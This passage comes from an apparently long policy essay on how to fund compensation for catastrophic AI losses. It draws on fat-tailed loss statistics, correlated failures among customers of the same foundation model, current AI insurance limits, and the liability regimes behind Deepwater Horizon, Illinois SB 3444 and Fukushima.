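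Nuclear power shows that the tail can get worse while everyday safety improves. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Accidents became less frequent, and the median damage among those that cost more than $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail grew much fatter, with a tail index of 0.5 to 0.6 after 1980. Fukushima in 2011 caused nearly 60 percent of the damage in the database.

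The paper suggests that better controls in complex systems tend to suppress small accidents but often lead to more or larger extreme ones. Something similar may be happening with AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the most serious incidents became costlier. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

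According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), engineers' safety analyses predicted nuclear accident losses with a finite mean, but actual losses followed a distribution with an infinite mean. This is a good reason not to base the size of an AI fund on developers' own risk assessments alone.

Cyber losses are probably the closest match for many AI scenarios, and researchers disagree about whether the average cyber loss is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite averages, whatever the business sector. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used a different database and found a tail index significantly above 1, which implies a finite average. It concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable, although the variance is infinite.

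Single-company losses matter less to a fund than events that hit many organizations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used an AI model to find such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They identified more than 150 "kittens", which cost less than $1 billion each, and four full catastrophes. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in their data from that year, because insurance payouts don't show the full economic loss.

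The paper's best fit implies a tail index of 0.74. (It reports 1.74 because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) The paper then projects how often larger events would happen, assuming that the largest event in the data cost $2 billion. Dividing each loss by the years between such losses roughly estimates what events of that size add to a fair levy.

| Loss of at least | Expected once every | Loss divided by years |
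|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4 years | $0.5 billion |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

The last column keeps rising, so the levy would depend mostly on events that nobody has seen. Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that two natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $200 billion and that the insurance market coped. This is a fair reason to think the market could cope with a $200 billion cyberattack, but not with larger ones.

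The projection is very uncertain. The 206-year figure has a standard deviation of 621 years, and a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the data about as well. The claims also predate AI models that can find and exploit new software flaws on their own. A legislature could use 0.74 as a starting guess for AI-run cyberattacks, but it has little reason to apply it to engineered pandemics or loss of control.

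### Infinite expected losses and finite wealth

An expected loss averages over every value of α that a person thinks possible. A legislator who is 99 percent sure that α is 2, but gives a 1 percent chance to 0.9, would therefore calculate an infinite expected loss.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that not knowing a key parameter fattens the tail of the outcomes people should expect, even after they learn from data. His "dismal theorem" combines this with the high value of extra consumption to people who have almost nothing left. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the model, which works as follows:

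1. The welfare from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. One more unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), which grows as people get poorer.
2. The value today of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is the average of βC^(−η) over all possible futures, where β discounts for time.
3. Let y be the natural logarithm of C. If nobody knows how widely y varies, the distribution people should use for it has a power-law tail.
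4. C^(−η) equals e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth beats any power law, so the average is infinite.

Suppose η is 2. If a society has lost 99 percent of its consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If it has lost 99.99 percent, an extra unit is worth 100 million times as much. If the tail probability falls with the cube of the distance in y, the second outcome is only eight times rarer than the first. It therefore counts 1,250 times as much in the average, and worse outcomes count even more.

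The model avoids an infinite result by assuming that consumption never falls below a small positive amount, D (for "death"). But the result then depends on D and grows without limit as D approaches zero.

Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the form of uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The average becomes finite if y has a thinner tail, or if the welfare function caps the value of extra consumption even for the very poorest. The second change seems reasonable, because the theorem taken literally implies that people should give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in a ruined future, however unlikely that future is, and no society behaves like this.

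Weitzman answered earlier criticism from Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas survive the criticism. A cost-benefit calculation is much less informative than it looks when the answer depends on how someone describes the very worst outcomes.

Another objection is that total wealth limits any loss in money, so the expected loss in dollars cannot be infinite. This deals with the infinite mean of the Pareto distribution, but it doesn't refute Weitzman, whose infinite expected loss is in welfare. In his model, the loss of welfare can be unbounded when a society loses everything it owns, even though the loss in dollars is finite.

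Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and they warn that imposing a cap can give varying or misleading results. At α = 0.7, for example, the average loss is $24 billion if any one loss is capped at $1 trillion, and $168 billion if the cap is $500 trillion, roughly the world's total wealth. If the yearly chance of a loss is 1 percent, the fair levy would be $241 million under the first cap and $1.7 billion under the second.

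The $500 trillion cap also lowers the unpaid shares in the earlier table, but not by enough to make the fund adequate. At α = 1.1, the $15 billion fund would leave 59 percent of the expected loss unpaid instead of 69 percent, and the $100 billion fund would leave 44 percent instead of 57 percent.

A legislature would probably do better to set an open ceiling on the losses the fund covers. The dismal theorem is driven by civilization-scale losses, after which no fund could pay anyone, so those losses justify spending on prevention rather than on a larger reserve. If the fund were responsible for losses only up to $1 trillion, the average covered loss at α = 1.1 would be about $6 billion, and a $100 billion fund would leave 22 percent of that average unpaid. That gap is still large, but governments have dealt with similar ones before.

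### When many customers depend on one model

Insurers normally manage risk by pooling it. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $1 billion, and in almost any year the total will be between $700 million and $1.3 billion. A $100,000 premium from each firm and a modest reserve are enough to cover the claims.

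Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that it fails for everyone at once. The expected loss is still $1 billion a year, and the fair premium is still $100,000. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims anything, and in the other year the claims total $100 billion.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let σ² be the variance of one customer's loss, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two customers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total for n customers is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

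variance of the average loss = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding customers shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change ρσ². If ρ is 0.1, even a very large pool diversifies risk no better than ten customers with uncorrelated losses would.

The market for AI models is concentrated enough for this to matter. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments (see the last section). If three providers split the market equally, and each one's model failed either for all its customers or for none, the average correlation between customers would be about one-third. An insurer's pool would then behave like one with three members, however many customers it had.

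Trout and colleagues give two reasons why the actual situation may be better. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. The backup should help a lot in an outage, but less if the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices, because developers then have no reason to switch.

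Some failures could also cross from one provider to another. Trout and colleagues list tricks that defeat every model's safeguards, malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in widely used software that connects agents to tools. So far, researchers have only demonstrated these attacks in tests, and fast patching may keep some of them from doing much damage. About 60 percent of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on comes from three companies. A single court ruling could also expand liability for thousands of insured firms at once.

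*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that the clearest new problem for insurers is dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Many of the other threats resemble familiar ones, such as professional errors or fraud.

Ordinary software already provides a precedent. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at many organizations at once. Estimates of the cost still vary widely. Henderson and colleagues use $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues put American losses in the tens of billions.

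Very fat tails can undermine pooling even when losses are independent. The variance formula assumes a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution has only if α is above 2. If the mean is infinite, pooling can increase each member's risk. For the Lévy distribution, for example, α is 0.5, and the average of ten independent losses has the same distribution as ten times a single loss, so each firm in a pool of ten would face ten times the risk it had alone. Limits on what each policy pays prevent this, but someone else must then bear the losses above those limits.

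### What AI insurance covers today

Current insurance cover for AI is very small compared with the losses a disaster could cause. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. For other businesses, the ceiling is the $25 million to $50 million already mentioned. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses Hurricane Katrina and the COVID-19 pandemic as reference points for catastrophic AI losses.

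| Loss | Estimated cost | Multiple of OpenAI's $300 million | Multiple of a $50 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 5 | 30 |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 417 | 2,500 |
| September 11 attacks, including lost output | $150 billion | 500 | 3,000 |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 53,000 | 320,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the insurers, because disaster estimates often include costs that no compensation fund would pay. Trout and colleagues, who supply the September 11 figure, attribute only about $56 billion of it to deaths and destroyed property. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and a weaker economy. The $56 billion alone is still 187 times OpenAI's cover.

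Developers can also pay from their own money, as Anthropic is doing with its settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they would own. Captives would organize their savings but bring in little outside money unless other insurers took on part of the risk. Friedman thinks it unlikely that any single AI firm could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the pandemic.

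Private insurance could grow a good deal. Trout and colleagues expect the market to provide some cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. Even if each policy had a low limit, the industry's losses could exceed this level, because one faulty model could trigger many policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, worries that one provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If each customer claimed the full amount of a $50 million policy, insurers would owe $50 billion for 1,000 losses and $500 billion for 10,000.

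Insurers therefore use exclusions as well as limits. Some policies exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that general policies often exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A business with a $50 million AI policy might collect the full amount if its own chatbot made an expensive mistake, but nothing if the underlying model failed for every customer on the same day.

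## Deepwater Horizon and payment beyond a legal limit

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days. Federal law capped BP's liability for other people's losses at $75 million, and the industry's fund could add at most $1 billion. BP and the other companies involved eventually paid about $67 billion, covering a loss too large for a fixed fund.

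### The rules in April 2010

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Ramseur (2010) explained the act to a Senate committee five weeks after the BP explosion, in *Testimony of Jonathan Ramseur*. Oil companies paid a levy of 8 cents a barrel into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which budget officials expected to hold about $1.6 billion by the end of that fiscal year. The fund paid for urgent cleanup, for restoring natural resources and for private losses that a polluter had not covered. It could spend up to $1 billion on one incident, including up to $500 million on natural resources.

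Like Superfund's, this levy had lapsed. It expired at the end of 1994 and returned only in 2006, by which time the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

The polluter was supposed to pay first. Under the act, published in GovInfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the company responsible for an offshore well is liable for all cleanup costs, plus up to $75 million for everything else, including lost earnings, damaged property and dead wildlife. The act also required the president to adjust its liability caps for inflation at least every three years, but the offshore cap had not changed since 1990.

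A company lost the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Misconduct by its contractors counted as well. A company also lost the cap if it failed to report the spill, cooperate with officials or obey cleanup orders.

By March 2015, BP's claims programs had paid individuals and businesses about $12.1 billion for economic losses, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. Under the cap, BP would have owed only $75 million of that, and the fund could have added $1 billion. Victims would have borne the remaining loss of roughly $11 billion unless they could recover it under state law, which the act left in force.

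### The escrow

On June 16, 2010, after its executives met President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into an escrow account for claims. It would pay in $5 billion a year and set aside $20 billion of its American assets as security, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. BP also promised not to use the legal cap on its liability, and it remained liable for anything above the $20 billion.

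BP canceled three quarterly dividends, according to a company statement that eNews Park Forest reprinted. It also planned to cut investment and sell $10 billion of assets, as PBS's *BP, Obama Agree on $20 Billion Fund for Oil Leak Claims* (2010) reported. Any money left in the escrow would go back to BP. The escrow therefore secured one company's debts. No other oil company paid into it, so it did not spread the risk across the industry as a hazard fund does.

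### Half a million claimants

Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of September 11, took over private claims on August 23, 2010. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility received more than 475,000 claims by the end of November. Its two main contractors at times had more than 3,400 people working on the claims, according to BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), an audit for the Justice Department.

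For the first three months, the facility made emergency payments. It checked a claimant's line of work and location, and if both qualified, it presumed that the spill had caused any drop in income. Later it presumed this only for most businesses right on the shore. Other businesses in Gulf counties had to show that their revenue had been doing better before the spill than after it. Those farther away also needed direct evidence linking their losses to the oil. The experts who designed the system expected the shoreline rule to pay some people who had lost nothing, but they accepted this so that claims could be paid quickly.

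From December 2010, claimants could choose between three kinds of payment:

- A quick payment gave $5,000 to an individual or $25,000 to a business that had already received money, with no further proof of loss. The claimant had to sign a release giving up the right to sue.
- An interim payment covered documented past losses and required no release.
- A full final payment covered past and future losses and required a release. To estimate future losses, the facility multiplied the claimant's 2010 losses after the spill by two, or by four for oyster harvesters.

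The release protected BP and every other company that might be liable. By August 2011 the facility had made $1.2 billion in quick payments and $0.9 billion in full final payments, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Some people who took the quick payments had probably suffered small losses, but others may have needed cash too badly to wait.

Claimants complained about delays, confusing letters and different treatment of similar businesses. They also doubted that Feinberg was independent. BP paid his firm $850,000 a month, as Insurance Journal reported, and could appeal awards above $500,000. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found in *Order and Reasons* (2011) that BP did not control individual decisions, but that Feinberg was not fully independent of BP. He barred Feinberg from calling himself neutral or telling claimants they did not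 need lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Feinberg Can't Claim Neutrality or Tell Claimants They Don't Need Lawyers*. By then more than 86,000 claimants had signed releases.

The facility paid $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 claimants, an average of about $28,000 each, according to the Department of Justice's *Audit of Gulf Coast Claims Facility Results in $64 Million*. The audit led to another $64 million for about 7,300 people whom the facility had underpaid or wrongly refused. Even so, the facility paid quickly by the standards of oil spills. Litigation over punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez spill was still in the Supreme Court 19 years after the accident.

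### The final bill

A court-supervised program replaced Feinberg's facility in June 2012, after BP settled with many of the private plaintiffs. The settlement had no overall limit, though it capped compensation for the seafood industry at $2.3 billion. BP later tried to halt payments, arguing that some were for losses the spill had not caused. An appeals court let the payments continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

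Claims by governments took longer. In September 2014, Judge Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent. That finding raised the maximum federal pollution penalty from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion, based on his later estimate that 3.19 million barrels had spilled. BP appealed, then settled with the United States and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion. The Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (2015) lists a $5.5 billion penalty, up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, up to $5.9 billion for state and local economic losses and $600 million for other claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* (2016) contains the main terms, under which BP pays in installments guaranteed by its parent company.

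The Congressional Research Service estimates that BP and the other responsible companies paid a total of about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. BP paid most of this. The rig's owner, Transocean, and a minority partner in the well together paid about $1.5 billion in federal settlements.

| | Deepwater Horizon | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spill levy | 8 cents a barrel | None since December 31, 2025 |
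| Offshore cleanup liability | No limit | No limit |
| Cap on other offshore damages | $75 million | About $134 million from 2014, with further inflation adjustments |
| Fund's limit per incident | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fund's limit for natural resources | $500 million | $750 million |
| Escrow | $20 billion | No requirement |
| Final bill | About $67 billion | |

Regulators adjusted the offshore cap in 2014. The fund can still pay for damages above a cap, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2014), and can reimburse a polluter that has paid more than its limit. Its levy expired at the end of 2025, according to KPMG's *Oil spill tax imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026).

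The fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024, far more than in 2010. But under its limit per incident, it could spend only $1.5 billion on a repeat of Deepwater Horizon, about 2 percent of the final bill. If the polluter could not pay, most victims would go uncompensated even though the fund still held more than $8 billion.

### Why BP paid, and whether an AI developer would

Everyone knew whose well was leaking in the Deepwater Horizon spill, but in nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*.

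After an AI-run cyberattack, the developer would be about as easy to identify as BP was if the attackers had used a model on the developer's servers and left records there. It would be much harder to identify if they had downloaded a model and run it themselves, or combined several models. Even an identified developer could argue that the attackers caused the harm, whereas BP had no attacker to blame for the spill.

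BP also had a large business that did not depend on the damaged well, so it could pay compensation by stopping dividends, selling oil fields and using future income. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that might similarly fund compensation after an AI disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their AI models, so a disaster could destroy the value of the company that has to pay for it.

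A developer worth $400 billion that causes $100 billion of damage could probably raise the money by selling assets and new shares if investors still valued it at $400 billion. But if regulators suspended its models, customers left and its value fell by 90 percent, selling the whole company would raise only $40 billion, leaving $60 billion unpaid. In finance this is called wrong-way risk, because the same event increases what the debtor owes and reduces its ability to pay.

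BP could seal the well and keep pumping oil elsewhere, but an AI developer might not know whether its other models shared the flaw that caused a disaster. Its value might fall much less, however, if customers could not easily replace its products. In the White House's *Meeting Obligations to the Gulf Coast* (2010), Obama said it was in everyone's interest for BP to remain "strong and viable". After an AI disaster, the government's safest response might be to shut down the developer's models, but that would also cut off the income meant to compensate victims. One option would be to keep the developer in business with public money, as Japan did with a failing nuclear operator after Fukushima.

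BP gave up less by waiving the cap than the size of the claims suggests. If it had expected $12 billion in private claims and only a 10 percent chance of keeping the cap in court, the cap would have been worth about $1.2 billion. BP also had unlimited liability for cleanup, which cost more than $14 billion, and was liable for federal penalties and claims under state law. Refusing to waive the cap would have meant a long legal fight over an uncertain saving when BP needed the government's cooperation.

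A developer might have a better reason to fight than BP did, because the Oil Pollution Act made BP strictly liable. No federal law defined responsibility for an AI disaster as of April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Damages under ordinary state law could be enormous, but victims would often have to prove that the developer's carelessness had caused their losses.

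The Oil Pollution Act required BP to set up a procedure for interim claims, but not to set aside $20 billion in advance. The Associated Press (2010) reported that BP agreed to put that money in escrow under pressure from the White House.

The pressure on an AI developer could be just as strong, and the US Treasury has so far refused to shield AI firms. But a president might hesitate to weaken a company that the military relied on, and would have less reason to fight for victims abroad. A legislature could avoid relying on the president by passing a law that required a developer to put assets in escrow soon after a disaster. This would speed up payment and stop the developer from moving them elsewhere, but would not help if the assets had already lost their value.

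### The Illinois bill

On February 4, 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which proposed to limit AI liability in a very different way. OpenAI supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of over $100 million. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm through either someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or its own actions, taken without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person committed them.

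A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

1. It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It had published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer with a similar protocol could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to European Union safety rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. It could skip the requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. The whole law would stop applying if federal rules overlapped with it.

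These conditions had important weaknesses. The shield covered ordinary negligence, so a careless developer could keep it. The second condition, read literally, applied only before release, so a developer that followed its protocol until launch and then stopped monitoring for misuse might still have kept its protection, unless a court found it had been reckless.

The threshold would also have created a strange incentive. If a developer's negligence led to an autonomous AI attack that destroyed $900 million of property without killing or injuring anyone, the developer could owe the full amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a polluter whose liability is capped still pays for offshore cleanup and the first $75 million of other damages, and a fund pays some of the rest. SB 3444 would have set the cap at zero and provided no fund.

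OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday. In testimony, the company warned against inconsistent state rules and called for a federal framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* noted that OpenAI had previously focused on opposing restrictive bills, and that critics thought this one was unusually permissive.

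The bill never left committee. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Another proposal from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would instead have created liability for defective AI products.

Illinois instead enacted its transparency law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires annual outside audits. It neither includes SB 3444's shield nor gives victims a new right to sue, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

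### Should AI liability have a cap?

Supporters of caps argue that nobody can sensibly insure or invest in a company that faces unlimited liability. With a cap, a company and its lenders know the most it could owe, and smaller firms may be able to compete with large ones that can survive a huge judgment. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for insurers than for shareholders, because insurers can limit what each policy pays even if the customer's liability is unlimited.

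The cap may also fail to provide that certainty if misconduct removes it. Ramseur quoted the Coast Guard's fund managers as saying that limits are "not usually well defined until long after response". The ruling that BP had been grossly negligent came more than four years after the explosion. SB 3444 would have had the same problem, because a developer would not know whether it was protected until a court had decided whether it had been reckless.

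In OpenAI's argument about access, the cap is a kind of subsidy. Without it, some developers might charge more or release less, and the public would lose useful products. But the subsidy comes from the people who are hurt. If AI's benefits to society justify public support, it would be fairer for taxpayers to provide it than for the victims of a cyberattack. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is a good argument for one federal rule, but that rule need not include a cap.

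The main argument against caps is that they weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a $50 million safety test would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. With full liability, the test saves the developer $100 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. With a $75 million cap, it saves only $750,000. Under SB 3444, it might save nothing if skipping the test was not reckless and the developer had not promised the test in its protocol. A judgment-proof developer has a similarly weak incentive even without a cap.

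Caps also go out of date, as the offshore limit did during its 24 years at $75 million. An AI cap could become too low much sooner if the damage a model can do keeps growing.

The best case for a cap is as part of a trade in which victims give up the chance of a very large award for faster, more reliable payment without having to prove carelessness. For this to work for AI, a law would need strict liability up to the cap, insurance or assets to guarantee that amount, and a fund for losses above it. The Oil Pollution Act had versions of all three, although its cap and fund were far too small for Deepwater Horizon. Under SB 3444, victims would give up their claims in return for a safety protocol and a transparency report.

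The right liability cap depends on how much the developer can pay. If a company could raise $40 billion, a $50 billion cap would not reduce victims' compensation, but it would do little to protect shareholders. A $1 billion cap would protect shareholders, but victims could lose up to $39 billion in compensation unless a fund or the government made up the difference.

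## Fukushima and losses beyond nuclear liability cover

Nuclear law has long contained the trade that SB 3444 lacked. Victims need not prove carelessness, and the reactor's operator must carry insurance to cover their claims. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO's compulsory cover was ¥120 billion, but its latest estimate of the compensation it owes is about 115 times as large. It has already paid most of that, almost entirely with money from the Japanese government, which will not recover it in full before 2050.

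### The nuclear bargain

Governments wrote special liability rules for reactors in the 1950s and early 1960s. Like a legislature considering AI today, they had no loss history to draw on and faced a public that could easily imagine the worst. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012) explains that the rules are similar across countries. Liability is strict. It is also exclusive, so only the operator is liable to victims, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator must hold insurance or another guarantee up to a set amount, and the state has a role beyond that amount. The international treaties originally capped operators' liability, but Japan, Germany and Switzerland chose not to limit it.

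Under exclusive liability, victims know from the first day whom to claim from. But reactor makers have less reason to consider victims when they design a reactor, and Japan even exempts them from its ordinary law on defective products. The rule would be harder to write for AI because a reactor has one licensed operator, while an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that built a product on its model, and an attacker who misused the product.

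### The American layers

The American version is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The table uses current figures from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
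| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

The average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million for the first layer in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the cover. That would pay for one total loss in every 333 years of running a site, before the insurers' costs. There are too few reactors for any insurer to spread this risk over many customers, so insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which divides each policy among many companies at home and abroad.

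The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, charges that every firm in a pool pays only after an accident. The NRC describes this layer as containing about $15 billion, but firms have only promised to pay that money. After a $5 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and the pool would owe the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor.

Reactor owners would pay their share in annual installments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a limit of $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the whole pool would raise at most $2.3 billion a year and need seven installments to pay out in full. This protects the owners' finances, but victims may have to wait unless somebody lends against the later installments. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

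The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

The total changes with inflation and the number of reactors. The NRC's 2011 fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief Funds* put it at just under $12 billion, when the pool had about 104 reactors. If the limit per reactor had stayed the same, the loss of nine reactors since then would have shrunk the pool by almost a tenth, leaving less money for victims of an accident at the remaining plants.

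No accident has reached the second layer. The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left and asked them to return any unspent money. Some did, sending back several thousand dollars. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. This is good evidence that the insurance works for ordinary losses, but not that the owners of 95 reactors would pay promptly after a disaster.

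Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, while supporters defend it as the trade described in the last section, a cap in return for faster and surer payment. Both are right, and the size of the subsidy depends on how bad the worst accidents are. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar American accident, it calculates a limit of $47.8 billion, a little over half the damage, because releases from three reactors could draw on the second layer three times. A single reactor that did $90 billion of damage would leave more than four-fifths of it to Congress.

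A pool that admits members by size can leave a gap in cover. Reactors under 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts, but one insurance policy of at most $74 million could cover all six. Laws that identify frontier AI models by training cost could leave a similar gap if a developer caused a disaster with several models, each just below the threshold.

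### Unlimited liability with ¥120 billion behind it

Under Japan's Compensation Act of 1961, described in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024), a nuclear operator has unlimited liability for damage its reactor causes. In practice, the company's assets limit what it can pay. The compulsory cover was ¥60 billion per site until January 2010, when a revision reported in World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* doubled it to ¥120 billion, where it remains today.

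Private insurers would not cover earthquakes or tsunamis. The government sold operators a separate indemnity for these, also up to ¥120 billion, so the state provided even the first layer of cover for Fukushima.

The act also exempted operators from liability for damage caused by "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The earthquake was the largest recorded in Japan, at magnitude 9.0, and the tsunami reached 38 meters in places, but the government judged that the exemption did not apply and that TEPCO was liable. If the exemption had applied, TEPCO would have owed nothing, and victims would have depended on the state's vague duty to take "necessary measures". An exemption for acts of war could be disputed in the same way after an AI-run cyberattack by a foreign government.

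For damage above the cover, the act required the government to aid the operator if the government thought aid necessary and the Diet, Japan's parliament, approved. Like Price-Anderson, it left politicians to decide how to handle losses above the cover.

### Why Japan kept TEPCO alive

TEPCO was already effectively insolvent when it asked for aid on May 10, 2011. Many people argued that it should go through bankruptcy like any other company, because otherwise taxpayers and customers would be rescuing the shareholders and banks that had profited from it.

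Yasufumi Takahashi, a government official who worked on the rescue, explained in the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2012 volume why the government refused. Japanese law put utility bondholders ahead of accident victims in a bankruptcy. Victims would have had to wait until the proceedings ended, and in a liquidation they could not have claimed for damage that arose later. A bankruptcy might also have interrupted emergency work at the reactors and the electricity supply to the region around Tokyo.

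The last two reasons are convincing. The first is less so, because the Diet had created the problem itself by giving bondholders priority. For AI, a legislature could avoid this by ranking disaster victims ahead of a developer's lenders. Lenders would then charge risky developers more interest, which would give those developers a safety incentive that TEPCO never had.

The Diet passed the rescue law on August 3, less than five months after the accident. The government insisted that it had no legal liability, only a "social responsibility" because it had promoted nuclear power. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2022 that the state was not liable for the accident.

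The law created what is now the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which began work in September 2011. The government and the nuclear industry each put in ¥7 billion. The corporation moves much larger sums as follows:

1. The government gives it special bonds, which it can exchange for cash whenever TEPCO needs money.
2. The government borrows that cash from banks for a year at a time, and renews the loans.
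3. The corporation grants the cash to TEPCO, which may spend it only on compensation. TEPCO does not have to repay these grants as such.
4. All the nuclear operators pay the corporation a general contribution every year. They can count it as a cost when they set electricity prices.
5. TEPCO also pays a special contribution out of its profits.
6. The corporation passes its surplus to the Treasury until the government has recovered what it paid in.

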